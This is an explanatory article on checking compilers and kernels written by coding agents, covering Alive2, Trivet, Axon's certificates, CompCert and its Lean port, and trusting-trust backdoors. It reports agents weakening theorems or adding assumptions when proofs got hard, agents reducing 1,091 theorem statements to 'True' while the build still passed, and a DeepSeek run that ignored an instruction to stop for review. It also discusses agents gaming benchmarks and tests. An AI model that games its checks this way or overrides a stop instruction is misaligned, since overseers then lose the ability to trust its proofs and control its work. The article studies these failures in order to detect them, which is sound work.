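Memorised source code is the hardest problem to rule out. Yang, Lieret and colleagues repeated their experiment but required agents to use a different programming language from the original program's, so that they couldn't repeat remembered code. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did noticeably worse, but all three GPT models did better, and the other models' scores hardly changed. These results are hard to interpret because the rule also pushed many agents towards Python, which may suit some of them better. Epoch AI screened MirrorCode's programs for signs that models had memorised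 them. Agents succeeded on several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation didn't dominate the results, but it can't rule out that memorisation helped.

The models that write C compilers have probably seen the source of many existing ones. This matters a lot for judging whether an agent could write a new kind of program, but much less for users of the compiler, since a remembered method for dividing by constants works as well as a newly invented one. For users, memorised tests are the greater danger, because they can raise a compiler's score without making it better at compiling other programs.

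## Can each compilation be checked instead of the whole compiler?

Someone compiling a program needs the compiler to translate that program correctly, not every possible program. In translation validation, a separate tool compares the compiler's output with its input after each compilation and tries to prove that the translation is correct. A successful proof covers every input the compiled program could receive, while a test covers only the inputs it runs. The method suits compilers written by agents because nobody has to prove the compiler itself correct, or even read it.

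The idea of checking each compilation predates coding agents. *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (2026) traces it to Pnueli and colleagues, who checked the translation of a program from a language called Signal into C.

### A small example

Lopes and Regehr, in *Alive2 Part 1*, give an example that looks like this in C:

```c
int before(int x, int y) { return x / y; }

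int after(int x, int y) {
    if (y == 0) return 8888;
    return x / y;
}
```

A compiler may translate `before` into `after`. The two functions differ only when y is 0, where `before` divides by zero. That is undefined behaviour, so the compiled code may do anything, including return 8888. A compiler may not translate `after` into `before`, because `after` must return 8888 when y is 0 and the translation would lose that guarantee.

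A validator therefore has to check for refinement, not equivalence.

### What Alive2 asks its solver

Both studies of agents' changes to LLVM relied on Alive2 to judge the optimised code. Alive2 takes a function in LLVM's intermediate language, before and after optimisation, and turns both versions into logical formulas. Write src(I) ⊒ tgt(I) for "on input I, the original function allows whatever the optimised one does". The optimisation is correct if

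∀I, src(I) ⊒ tgt(I)

Alive2 passes the opposite claim to Z3, a program that searches for solutions to logical formulas:

∃I, ¬(src(I) ⊒ tgt(I))

If Z3 finds such an input, Alive2 prints it as a counterexample. For the translation of `after` into `before`, the counterexample has y = 0. If Z3 proves that no such input exists, the optimisation is correct. In practice Alive2 makes several smaller checks, such as whether the optimised function can run into undefined behaviour when the original doesn't, whether it can return a different value, and whether it can leave something different in memory.

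*Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes a bug that ordinary testing could easily miss. To save instructions, LLVM changed a left-to-right sum of four signed bytes, a + b + c + d, to (a + c) + (b + d). Suppose a and c are 100 while b and d are −100. The original running totals are 0, 100 and 0, which all fit in a signed byte. The new version starts with 100 + 100 = 200, which exceeds the maximum of 127.

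An ordinary processor would wrap both partial sums around and still get 0. But LLVM had left a flag on the additions marking them as never overflowing, and a later optimisation could rely on that flag and produce wrong code. LLVM's developers fixed the bug by removing the flag.

Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on about 36,000 functions from LLVM's tests. It flagged 121 violations of refinement, of which 15 came from bugs in Alive2 or from tests designed to fail. They reported 47 new bugs to LLVM's developers, who had fixed 28 of them by publication.

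LLVM was passing these tests at the time. Lopes and Regehr explain that a test of whether LLVM turns a division by a power of two into a shift might only look for a shift instruction in the output. Alive2 checks that the shift gives the right answer for every input.

Some violations arose because LLVM's developers had never settled the rules of the intermediate language. For example, the `select` instruction chooses between two values, but the documentation was vague about what happens when one of them is the result of an overflow. Lopes and colleagues found that parts of LLVM interpreted this in several different ways. Each part could be correct by its own interpretation, but together they still miscompiled programs. A validator exposes such disagreements because it applies one definition everywhere.

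### What "bounded" leaves out

Alive2 is a *bounded* validator. It replaces each loop with a fixed number of copies of the loop's body and ignores any run that would need more. If a miscompilation first appears on the tenth iteration and Alive2 makes only four copies, it will miss the bug. Checking some optimisations requires many copies. If LLVM combines 32 iterations into one, Alive2 needs at least 64 copies of the original body to cover two iterations of the new loop. But more copies make the formulas larger, so Z3 runs out of time or memory more often.

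Alive2 also examines one function at a time, so it can't check inlining, which copies one function into another. Lopes and colleagues tried it on 36 known LLVM bugs, and it missed seven. Five involved a called function changing one of its caller's local variables, which Alive2 assumed couldn't happen. Another needed about 65,000 loop iterations, and the last involved an infinite loop.

They also used Alive2 while compiling five real programs, including SQLite and the compression tool bzip2. Adding up their results gives these totals for the pairs of functions that Alive2 tried to check:

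| Result | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proved correct | 5,364 | 22% |
| Found incorrect | 84 | 0.3% |
| Ran out of time or memory | 5,934 | 24% |
| Used features that Alive2 didn't support | 12,840 | 53% |

Alive2 worked well for finding bugs, catching 84 incorrect translations in ordinary programs. It would have been much less useful for deciding which changes to keep, because a compiler that kept only the changes Alive2 could prove correct would have discarded 78% of its changes.

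A proof from Alive2 is also only as reliable as its solver, Z3. While developing Alive2, Lopes and colleagues found six bugs that could make Z3 give a wrong answer.

Language models can now handle some of the cases that the solver cannot. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents Trivet, a tool that uses the proof language Lean. A small program called the kernel checks proofs written in Lean. An ordinary program outlines each proof and deals with the cases in which the original code has undefined behaviour. A language model fills in the rest while also looking for a counterexample, in case the optimisation is wrong.

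Liao and colleagues tested Trivet on 74 valid and 74 invalid optimisations. It proved all the valid ones and refuted 73 of the invalid ones. On 30 valid optimisations without loops, all for integers of a fixed size, Trivet proved all of them, while Alive2 proved 20 and timed out on the other ten. Trivet can also prove an optimisation for integers of every size at once, and it can handle some loops without limiting the number of iterations.

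The model can't get a false result accepted by changing what it has to prove, because Trivet rejects any proof that alters the theorem or either version of the code. Trivet also rejects proofs that leave a gap or add an assumption. But the 148 optimisations were selected examples, so the results don't show how much of SQLite could be validated with Trivet.

### Certificates in Axon

LLVM doesn't tell Alive2 why an optimisation is correct, so Alive2 has to find a proof without that information. The optimiser can supply the reasoning more easily, because it already has the analysis it used to decide which instructions to move. In credible compilation, each optimisation produces the new code and a certificate that records why the new code is equivalent to the old code or refines it. A checker then checks each step of the certificate. If any step fails, the compiler discards the optimisation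 and continues with the code it had before.

*Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) applies this to a whole compiler. Claude Code wrote Axon in Lean in 34 days under Rinard's supervision, using Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. About 31,000 of its 38,000 lines are theorems and proofs. Axon compiles a small language modelled on Fortran, which has numbers, true-or-false values, one-dimensional arrays, `if` and `while`, but no procedures. Lean has checked proofs of the basic translation into assembly and of the certificate checker, but the optimisations have no proofs of their own.

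A certificate lists the variables whose final values matter and the type of every variable. The rest of it has three parts, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose an optimisation replaces a variable with its known value:

```
   original          optimised
1  a = 4             a = 4
2  b = a * n         b = 4 * n
3  halt              halt
```

- **Facts about one program.** In the original, a equals 4 at line 2.
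- **Relations between the programs.** At line 2, n has the same value in both. At line 3, so does b.
- **Matching steps.** When the optimised program goes from line 2 to line 3, the original does the same.

The checker works with symbols instead of particular numbers. It starts from the relation at line 2, carries out the matching steps and gets a × n for b in the original and 4 × n in the optimised program. Since a is 4, the two are equal, which confirms the relation at line 3. The steps don't have to match one-to-one. If an optimisation combines a multiplication and an addition into one instruction, the certificate matches that instruction with the two in the original.

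Rinard counts 31 conditions that the checker tests. One is that the optimised program must not divide by zero where the original didn't.

### A rejected optimisation

Axon's register allocator decides which variables can share a register. Two variables can share one if the program never needs both values at the same time. Random testing later exposed a mistake in how the allocator treated values that nobody reads. Here is a simplified example:

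```
x = 5
y = 9        (the program later overwrites y without reading it)
z = x + 1
```

The program never reads the 9, so the allocator treated x and y as non-conflicting and put both in register 1. In the resulting code, the second line overwrites the 5 with 9, and z becomes 10 instead of 6.

The certificate for this code must record that register 1 holds the value of x when the third line begins. The checker follows the second line, finds that register 1 now holds 9 while x is still 5 in the original, and rejects the certificate. Axon then drops the register allocation, and the program runs more slowly but computes 6. The agent fixed the bug by making every assignment conflict with all the values still needed at that point, even if the program never reads the assigned value.

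An optimisation that is wrong in general can still be useful if a checker rejects the cases it gets wrong. An early version of one Axon optimisation assumed that if a loop sets a variable to a constant, the variable has that value throughout the loop. This fails when the loop sets the variable to several different constants, and the checker rejected those cases. In loops with only one assignment to the variable, the optimisation worked and the checker accepted it.

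### What certificates cost

The checker has about 1,000 lines of code, and its proof has more than 4,500. The optimisations it checks have about 1,350 lines, roughly half of which produce certificates. The checker and its proof are therefore about four times as long as the code being checked, but the agent has to prove the checker only once. When Claude suggested a better way to choose which values stay in registers, it implemented the change within minutes without changing any proofs. Rinard's *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development* (2026) compared certificates with full proofs on three optimisations, and the full proofs took substantially more work.

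Checking also takes time during every compilation. In Rinard's tests on the Livermore benchmarks, 24 small numerical programs, the slowest to compile took 103 seconds with optimisation and 1.1 seconds without. For the simpler optimisations, checking took about 90% or more of the optimisation time. The optimised programs ran over five times faster on average than the unoptimised ones, but took about 2.2 times as long to run as the same programs compiled with GCC's Fortran compiler at `-O2`.

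When a proof got difficult, the agent also sometimes weakened the theorem, added an assumption or left part of the proof unfinished, and argued that this was acceptable. Lean would accept a correct proof of a weakened theorem, so someone has to read the theorem statements, even if nobody reads the proofs.

### Testing the parts without a proof

Axon's proofs cover the translation from a program held in memory as a tree to assembly instructions whose behaviour is described by a formal model of the processor. They don't cover the parser that builds the tree, the printer that writes the assembly text, or the model itself. Rinard looked over these parts during development and thought they were broadly plausible, but did not audit them rigorously.

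In the later study of testing and repair, from July 2026, Rinard had Claude Opus 4.8 test the compilers with random programs and fix the bugs it found. Claude also used the tests to look for optimisations that the certificate checker rejected.

| What the tests covered | Before the repairs | Repairs | After the repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor model and assembly printer | 6,760 of 8,200 programs exposed a defect | 5 | 0 of 4,600 |
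| Optimisations and certificate checker | 28 kinds of rejection over all rounds | 14 | None in the last 3,758 programs |
| Parser and source printer | All 13,770,000 programs failed | 4 | 0 of 18,075,000 |

For the first group, the agent's script generated sequences of 6 to 32 assembly instructions. It worked out each sequence's result with the formal model, ran the sequence on a real processor and compared the two results. The failure rate was 82%, which a few faults can produce. If a tenth of the instructions in these sequences were affected, about 80% of the sequences would contain at least one affected instruction.

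The faults were still serious. In some instructions, the printer ignored the requested registers and always used the same one. The model compared floating-point numbers as if they were integers, which reversed the order of negative numbers, so −2 counted as greater than −1. Axon's proofs show that the compiled code is correct according to the model, so where the model is wrong, a program can misbehave even though its proof is valid. The five repairs cost $17.80.

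The optimisation tests used three methods in turn, modelled on Csmith, skeletal enumeration and equivalence modulo inputs. The first led to 13 repairs, the second to one and the third to none, at a total cost of roughly $150. Rinard identifies only one optimisation as wrong, the register allocation that overwrote a live value. Most of the other rejections involved valid optimisations, and eight of the 14 repairs made the checker accept more of them. For example, the checker had rejected divisions in which the number being divided was a constant, although only the divisor can cause a division by zero. Each time the agent changed the checker, it also had to repair the proof that the checker was sound.

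In the third group, the script generated a program as a tree, printed it as source text, parsed the text and compared the new tree with the original. Every program failed on its first line because the printer wrote a separate declaration for each variable and the parser accepted only one declaration. All 13.77 million failures therefore had the same cause. Apparently nobody had tried the printer and parser together. Fixing this mismatch exposed three more, and the four repairs cost $4.55 in total.

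### Fresh programs as a test for gaming

Axon's agent developed the compiler using the Livermore benchmarks, so the agent could have written code that worked only on those 24 programs. Fresh random programs can test for this, as they did for CCC. The failures stopped after 23 repairs, whereas new programs would have kept failing if Axon or its repairs had worked only on the programs used to develop them.

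Rinard also examined the code of each repair, found no sign of gaming, and concluded that Axon's mistakes were isolated and that the agent hadn't systematically gamed its development tests.

The evidence for this is good, but its strength varies between the three groups. It is strongest for the processor model, because the right answers came from a real processor that the agent had no influence over. But those tests covered only what the instructions do. Earlier in development, Axon had put values in a register that macOS reserves. An ordinary test program exposed the mistake, which the proof could easily have missed because the instructions worked as the model described.

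The parser test is weaker, because a parser and a printer can share a mistake. Suppose the parser reads `10 - 3 - 2` as 10 − (3 − 2), which is 9 instead of 5. If the printer also leaves out the brackets, it writes that tree as `10 - 3 - 2`, the parser reads it back as the same tree, and the test passes. The compiled program then gives the wrong answer, even with a proof that the compiler translated the tree correctly, because the tree itself was wrong. Comparing the results with those of an equivalent Fortran program, compiled by an independent compiler, would catch this.

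For the optimisations, the tests counted rejections, and an agent can prevent rejections by optimising less. Two of the 14 repairs did something like this by skipping cases that were hard to certify. Rinard points out that in one of them the compiler had been discarding the optimisation anyway, so the programs were no slower than before. But a run with no rejections could mean either that the certificates are excellent or that the compiler has stopped optimising, so testers would also need to measure how fast the compiled programs run.

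Agents also wrote all the test tools. The tools exposed so many failures that they clearly weren't designed to let Axon pass, but they could still have gaps. An agent that overlooks a case in the compiler may also overlook it in the tests. The second and third methods for testing optimisations started from programs that the first had generated, so they probably shared many of its omissions.

The language also matters because it has no procedures, pointers or dynamic memory. A compiler for it has far fewer combinations of features to get wrong than a C compiler, and random tests stop finding new failures sooner. Rinard cautions that the findings may not carry over to compilers for larger languages.

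### Faults that someone planted

Random testing works on ordinary bugs because nobody chose when they appear, but someone who plants a fault will make sure it appears only when needed. Suppose a compiler produces wrong code only if the source contains one particular 32-bit number. If each random program contains 20 random constants, then 200,000 programs, the number Regehr ran overnight on CCC, have only about a 0.1% chance of including it.

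Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how to hide such a fault even from people who read the compiler's source. Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described it in these steps:

1. Add code to the C compiler that recognises the Unix login program and makes the compiled version accept a second, secret password.
2. Add more code that recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both additions when compiling it.
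3. Compile this compiler and install the result.
4. Remove both additions from the source.

The source no longer contains the additions, but the installed compiler puts them back whenever it compiles a new version of itself. When a compiler compiles itself, developers compare successive stages, but this doesn't reveal the additions because the compromised compiler reproduces itself exactly.

*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) describes a way to detect this with a second compiler, T. The tester first uses T to compile s, the source code of the suspect compiler A. The resulting compiler contains different instructions from A, because T translates differently, but it should behave as s describes. The tester then uses it to compile s again. If A came from s, this second output should match A bit for bit, because two compilers that behave alike should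 translate the same source in the same way. If A contains something hidden, the two files differ, because A took no part in producing the second output.

T can be slow, have bugs of its own, and even contain a planted fault, as long as that fault doesn't affect this comparison in the same way as A's. The compiler that s describes must always give the same output for the same input, so it can't insert the current time, for instance. Wheeler first demonstrated the method on tcc, a small C compiler, with GCC as T. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) adds a formal proof and applies the method to GCC and to a Lisp compiler with a planted fault.

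The dissertation also covers compilers that don't compile themselves. To check a suspect copy of CCC, which is written in Rust, a tester would use a second compiler to build the Rust compiler from source, build CCC with that Rust compiler, and compare the new build with the suspect copy.

A match shows only that the executable corresponds to the source. If the source contains a planted fault, the executable will contain it too. Faults in the source are the greater worry for agent-written compilers, because there is no need to keep a fault out of the source when nobody reads it.

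Checking each output can catch a planted fault in either place, however it got into the compiler. Even if the fault is so rare that no test triggers it, it can change the login program only when someone compiles that program, and a validator would check that compilation. Accepting the secret password is a behaviour that the source doesn't allow, so refinement fails.

The validator has to cover the whole path from source to executable, though. Alive2 checks only LLVM's optimisations, so it would miss a password added when LLVM generates the machine code. It also can't detect a secret password in the login program's source. If someone compiles the validator with the compromised compiler, that compiler could recognise the validator and alter it to accept everything. Axon's checker is part of the compiler's executable, so anyone who can tamper with that executable can remove the check.

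Other programs may also change the file after compilation. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026) describes an attack on the Linux distribution NixOS through `strip`, a tool that removes unneeded information from executables. The altered `strip` copied its changes into each new version of itself and modified other programs as it processed them, so checking only the compiler's output would not have revealed the attack.

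## What does a proof of the whole compiler establish?

A validator has to check every compilation, and the compiler loses an optimisation whenever the check fails. A proof about the compiler needs checking only once and covers every program it will ever compile. The best-known example is CompCert, whose developers wrote most of the compiler and all of the proof in Coq (now called Rocq), a proof assistant similar to Lean.

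### CompCert's theorem

Write Comp(S) = OK(C) for "given the source program S, the compiler reports no error and produces C". The theorem is then

∀S, C, Comp(S) = OK(C) ⇒ (S safe ⇒ (∀B, C ⇓ B ⇒ S ⇓ B))

The part in the outer brackets is refinement, which means that a safe source program allows everything the compiled program can do. The theorem establishes this for every program that compiles without an error, which no amount of testing can do.

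According to CompCert's *Context and motivations*, the compiler's proof means that if someone has proved that a source program meets some requirement, such as never reading outside its arrays, the compiled program meets it too. But both proofs must use the same rules for C. Gernot Heiser, who led the design of the verified kernel seL4, argued against relying on CompCert for that kernel partly because nobody could be certain that the rules matched.

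### Proof by simulation

Leroy proves the theorem by showing that the compiled program can match the source program's behaviour as it runs. Strictly, this establishes the converse, that if a safe source program has some behaviour, the compiled program can have it too. The theorem then follows if the compiled program is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always lead to the same behaviour. For example, if the source program prints 6 and stops, the compiled program can do the same, and because it has only one possible behaviour, it can't do anything else.

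CompCert translates a program in many small passes, and each pass has its own proof. These proofs combine into a single proof because if the assembly refines an intermediate program and the intermediate program refines the source, then the assembly refines the source.

To prove one pass correct, the developer defines a relation between the states of the program before and after the pass. The relation must hold at the start. Whenever it holds and the original program takes a step, the new program must be able to take matching steps, with the same input and output, after which the relation holds again. Leroy's example is register allocation, which could change a program like this:

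```
   before             after
1  t = n * 2          r1 = r2 * 2
2  u = t + 1          r1 = r1 + 1
3  return u           return r1
```

The compiler keeps n in register r2 and puts both t and u in r1. Leroy compares a variable with its register only when the program may still read the variable's current value. Requiring every variable to equal its register would be too strict, because if n is 5, t is still 10 at line 3 while r1 holds 11. Just before line 2, Leroy's relation requires t = r1. Both programs then add 1, so u = r1 just before line 3, and both return the same number.

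A pass that deletes useless instructions needs an extra condition in its proof, because the new program does nothing when the original carries out a deleted instruction. If this could go on forever, an endless loop in the original would count as matching a new program that never looped and went on to do something else. Blazy, one of CompCert's contributors, explains that the proof therefore assigns a non-negative whole number to each state of the original program, and this number must fall with every step that the new program doesn't match. The number can't fall forever, so the new program must eventually take a step too.

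The version of CompCert that Leroy described in 2009 had 42,000 lines of Coq and took about three person-years of work. Of those lines, 14% were compiler algorithms and 76% were proof. Leroy avoided having to prove the hardest part of register allocation, choosing the registers. An unproved program chooses them and a proved checker examines the choice, much as in Axon, except that CompCert stops with an error if the check fails.

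### What lies outside the theorem

The theorem covers the translation of a tree that represents the C program into a list of assembly instructions. It does not cover most of the work of turning source text into that tree, or the later steps of printing the instructions as text, assembling and linking. The proof also takes the formal rules for C and for the processor as given.

Everything that the proof assumes to be right and doesn't check is the trusted base. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, went through it part by part, in CompCert and two modified versions. None of the faults they describe was in a proved part:

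| Part of the trusted base | Example of a fault |
|---|---|
| Reading the source | `sizeof(t)` referred to the wrong `t`, so an array had 3 elements instead of 4 |
| Expanding compound instructions | Copying a block of memory could produce wrong code on four kinds of processor |
| Printing the assembly | Some multiply-and-add instructions had their operands in the wrong order |
| Model of the processor | Some instructions overwrote registers that the model treated as unchanged |

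The errors in the processor model apparently never led to wrong code, because CompCert didn't keep anything important in those registers. But if a developer had added a common optimisation that leaves a function's return address in its register instead of saving it to memory, an instruction could have overwritten the address and sent the program to the wrong place. Monniaux and Boulmé note that even then "all proofs would go through".

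The trusted base also includes Coq itself, the compiler for the language OCaml, and the tool that converts Coq code to OCaml. Coq's developers have found about one critical bug a year, but Monniaux and Boulmé consider it very unlikely that someone would exploit one by accident and not notice. This is less reassuring for an agent that tries thousands of proofs and keeps whatever the checker accepts, because it is more likely than a human author to stumble on such a bug.

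Random testing gave similar results. Yang and colleagues found six bugs in CompCert's unproved front end that made it silently produce wrong code. One affected the expression `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The right side is an `int` equal to 0 or 1, so the answer must be 1, but the compiled code returned 0, as an unsigned comparison would. Two more bugs came from the processor model, which left out the limit on a 16-bit instruction field. CompCert tried to reserve 44,432 bytes of stack with an instruction that can reach only 32,768. The assembler rejected the instruction, so no wrong program resulted.

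CompCert's main developer responded to the front-end bugs partly by extending the proof to cover C's integer conversions. Yang and colleagues then spent about six CPU-years testing the development version and found no case where it generated wrong code. Every other compiler they tested had bugs in its optimiser.

Developers can keep shrinking the trusted base this way. Framatome, which makes safety systems for nuclear power plants, uses CompCert to compile code that its tools generate from diagrams. In *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform*, Berard and Kreckel (2026) describe how they handled memory copying, the operation that had gone wrong on four kinds of processor. They wrote a proved pass that expands each copy into ordinary instructions, so the unproved code no longer has to do this. They also had the compiler merge neighbouring copies to make the programs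 faster.

### Porting the proof with agents

Agents can now do proof work on this scale. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how one expert directed parallel agents to port CompCert's proved core from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. The agents, which ran GPT-5.6 Sol and later GPT-6 Astra, proved all 4,908 theorems and other obligations on the project's list, including the correctness theorem for the whole core. Only three of the expert's 1,071 substantive messages proposed a technical solution.

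The agents first translated the definitions and theorem statements and left most of the proofs for later, so that many agents could work at once. Other agents then compared the translations with the Rocq originals. In the first audit, they found 1,091 statements that the translating agents had reduced to `True`.

The project had built successfully, for two reasons. The main file didn't import any of the translated modules, so what looked like a build of the whole project compiled only that file. But Lean would have accepted the empty statements anyway, as this small example shows:

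```lean
def double (n : Nat) : Nat := n + 3
theorem double_correct : True := trivial
```

The function is wrong, since it turns 5 into 8. The theorem's name suggests that someone has proved the function correct, but Lean treats the name only as a label. Lean checks whether the proof establishes the statement, which is the part after the colon. It accepts `True` as a statement, which always holds, and `trivial` as a proof of it. Lean cannot detect that the author meant to write `∀ n, double n = 2 * n`, which nobody could have proved for this function.

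An empty theorem statement, such as `True`, usually makes another proof fail once that proof needs the theorem. The proof of CompCert's main theorem uses the fact that each pass preserves behaviour, which doesn't follow from `True`. But most of the proofs hadn't been written yet, so nothing had failed. No other proof has to rely on the main theorem, so if an agent made its statement empty, every proof in the project could still succeed.

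Wang and colleagues treat the 1,091 statements as translation errors and don't say why the agents wrote them. The expert tentatively suggested replacing each `True` with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for something missing. An agent pointed out that this was also wrong, because the exact statements had to be restored and only their proofs could be left out.

The agents went through 11 broad rounds of review. Checking and repairing the definitions and statements used about 59% of the project's recorded tokens, far more than proving the theorems did. Even so, 25 of the 166 units had no accepted result in the last review of the list of obligations, and the expert waived some of the planned final checks.

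Work on the proofs later exposed two mistakes that the reviews had missed. In one, converting the number 1.0 from single to double precision and then to an integer gave 0. In the other, a theorem about floating-point numbers was missing two assumptions, and the agents found a counterexample. Both mistakes made some statements false, so the agents couldn't prove them. Proof work tends to reveal statements that are too strong to be true, but not ones that are too weak.

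### Comparing the port with the original

The Lean theorem relates the new compiler to the new project's rules for C and for the processor. Nobody has proved that these rules match the originals in CompCert, so Wang and colleagues tested the port against CompCert in three ways.

They first compared the output of compiled programs, which differed between the two compilers on 37 of 22,062 test records. Two of these involved undefined behaviour, and the other 35 passed structs to GCC-compiled code, which reads them from different places.

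They then compared the compilers' intermediate code, in the language that CompCert uses for most of its optimisations. With optimisation on, the code was byte-for-byte identical after each of nine stages for all 18,807 programs that they could compare.

Comparing the intermediate code at each stage is a stricter test than comparing output, because a program can be compiled in many ways that give the same output. If an agent translated common subexpression elimination badly, so that it missed some repeated calculations, the compiled programs would be slower but still correct, as with CCC's idle version of this optimisation. The theorem would still hold, but the intermediate code would differ, and the first stage with a difference would show which pass was at fault.

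Wang and colleagues tested whether the comparison could detect such mistakes by deliberately introducing some. For example, they made common subexpression elimination discard every value it had read from memory whenever the program wrote to memory. This changed the intermediate code in 39 of 180 programs, always at the right stage. For every altered pass they tried, the comparison detected the change in at least one program.

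Their third test covered 202 functions that define operations such as integer arithmetic, type conversions and the storage of numbers in memory. The functions gave identical results on 37.4 million inputs. The proof can't replace this test, because the rules for C and the rules for the processor share many of these definitions. If the definition of addition were wrong, it would be wrong in both sets of rules, and the proof could still succeed.

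None of the tests runs the complete rules for C. The theorem applies only to safe programs, so if the new rules mistakenly made every signed addition undefined, few programs would count as safe, and the theorem would guarantee nothing about the rest. The theorem's wording would stay the same, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such a mistake wouldn't change any test result.

### Making compiled programs faster

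Wang and colleagues then asked agents to make the compiled programs faster while keeping the theorem. Each of three models had 24 hours of active work on the Rocq version and 24 on the Lean version. The table gives the reduction in running time compared with the original CompCert, averaged over 29 small programs:

| Model | Rocq version | Lean version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.3% | 11.7% |
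| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.8% | 5.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 | 0.6% | 2.3% |

Astra added three optimisations to the Lean version, each with a proof. One of them, loop unrolling, copies the body of a loop so that the compiler can optimise several iterations together. Another reorders neighbouring instructions that don't depend on each other. The original and reordered programs are briefly in different states, because each has executed an instruction that the other hasn't, so the proof has to account for the difference until both programs have executed the two instructions.

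The small differences in the table mean little. Three measurements of the Lean version before the agents changed it ranged from 3.2% faster than CompCert to 0.4% slower, over a larger set of programs. This variation is too small to explain Astra's result, but each model worked on each version only once, so it isn't clear that Lean was the reason. Astra's compiler also took about twice as long as CompCert to compile a program.

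The agents measured their progress on the same programs that produced these figures, so the gains may be smaller on other programs. Wang and colleagues looked through Astra's and DeepSeek's changes and found no code that recognised particular benchmarks. An agent may still choose optimisations that suit only the benchmarks, but because the theorem is fixed, it can't gain speed by having a proved pass miscompile other programs.

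The agents still needed supervision in other ways. DeepSeek had instructions to stop for review if it found records of earlier optimisation work. It found some in both runs and carried on.

### What a reviewer still has to read

Someone who wants to rely on a proved compiler needs to read the project carefully, except for the proofs, which make up most of it, and the statements about individual passes. The reader can skip those statements because if they were too weak, the proof of the main theorem would fail.

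The reviewer checks that the main theorem covers every source program, that it describes the compiler people will actually run, and that nobody has added an assumption to it.

The definitions the proof uses include the rules for C and for the processor, and the meanings of "safe" and "observable behaviour". They are much shorter than the proofs. In Leroy's 2009 version, the definitions of all the languages made up 10% of the lines, and the main theorem depends directly on only the definitions of the first and last languages.

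An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. A single false one, such as 0 = 1, makes it possible to prove anything. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, and the port uses only Lean's three standard ones.

**The rest of the trusted base.** The parser, the assembly printer, the assembler and the linker need ordinary testing.

An agent trying to cheat will look for weaknesses in the same places. A proof leaves no untried inputs to exploit, so the easiest way to cheat is to change what the proof has to establish. Axon's agent sometimes weakened a theorem when the proof got difficult. Like Trivet, the system in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) doesn't let the agent change the statement. It also rejects any proof that contains `sorry` or an axiom that isn't on an approved list. *FVSpec* (2026), a set of proof tasks based on tests of real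 Python code, only reports extra axioms to reviewers.

Freezing the statement helps only if the statement was right. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used agents to audit CLEVER, a benchmark in which models write Lean programs and prove them correct. They found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 tasks, although CLEVER's creators had accepted every one. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) argues that as agents get better at code and proofs, the bottleneck becomes writing a specification that captures what people want.

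Compilers are easier than most software in this respect, because one short theorem covers every program and a published standard defines the language. The hard part is turning that standard into formal rules. Leroy called this perhaps the most delicate issue and suggested having experts review the rules and testing them by running them as a program. CompCert includes an interpreter that does this, and it can reveal rules that make too much undefined. Monniaux and Boulmé describe a case with bit-fields, which are parts of a struct that occupy only a few bits. If a program wrote to a bit-field in a new local variable and then read it back, the interpreter stopped and reported undefined behaviour, although C defines the result.

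## How is agent-written operating-system code tested?

An operating-system kernel shares a computer's processors, memory and devices among the other programs. In Linux, it also contains most drivers, which control devices, and file systems, which organise data on disks. Agents now write such code, but compiler-testing methods only partly work on it.

### Why a kernel is harder to test than a compiler

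A compiler reads some files, writes others and exits. The same input normally gives the same output, so a test that fails today will fail again tomorrow. A kernel's results can depend on timing. Suppose a kernel keeps its free pages of memory in a list: A, B, C. To hand out a page, it reads the first entry and then removes it from the list. On a machine with two processors, this can happen:

1. Processor 1 reads the first entry, A.
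2. Processor 2 reads the first entry, which is still A.
3. Both remove A from the list and hand it out.

If two processors read the same free page from the kernel's list before either removes it, two programs can end up sharing that page and overwriting each other's data. The kernel should use a lock to make the second processor wait. Without the lock, a test can still pass thousands of times before the bug appears, because the gap between reading and removing the page may last only nanoseconds. Heavy load makes the bug more likely to appear.

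*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) lists sources of concurrency besides multiple processors: interrupts from timers and devices, disks that write directly to memory, and hardware that reads the kernel's memory tables while the kernel is changing them. The power can also fail at any point.

The result of an operation also depends on earlier events. For example, saving a file may work on an empty disk but fail on a nearly full one, and the code that handles a full disk seldom runs. Much of a driver's code runs only if the test machine has the right device.

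Testers also often lack a second implementation to compare with. Regehr could find CCC's miscompilations because GCC and LLVM gave the right answer for each program. But two correct kernels may run programs in different orders or store a file in different places, and a new device may have no other driver to compare against.

Even experienced kernel developers find many of their mistakes only after release. In *Sharpen the Spec, Cut the Code*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2025) studied the history of ext4, a widely used Linux file system. One feature, "fast commit", needed 9 commits for its first version and about 80 more for repairs and maintenance. In one of the bugs, a function exited early, which skipped some cleanup and lost updates to the file system's records.

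### The main tools

Linux developers use several kinds of tests, and each has its own blind spots:

| Tool | What it feeds in | What counts as failure | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| KUnit, Linux's unit tests | Direct calls to single kernel functions | A wrong result | Faults between parts of the kernel |
| kselftest, Linux's self-tests | Small programs that use one kernel feature | A wrong result | Rare timings and untested features |
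| Linux Test Project | Programs that make system calls, some under heavy load | A wrong result or error code, or a crash | Unusual sequences of calls |
| xfstests | Operations on files and whole file systems | Unexpected output, or damage that a checking program finds | Most of the states a power cut can leave |
| syzkaller | Random sequences of system calls | A crash, a hang or a detector's warning | Wrong results that set off no alarm |
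| Crash-consistency testers | File operations with simulated power cuts | Lost or damaged data after a restart | Sequences and crash points they don't try |

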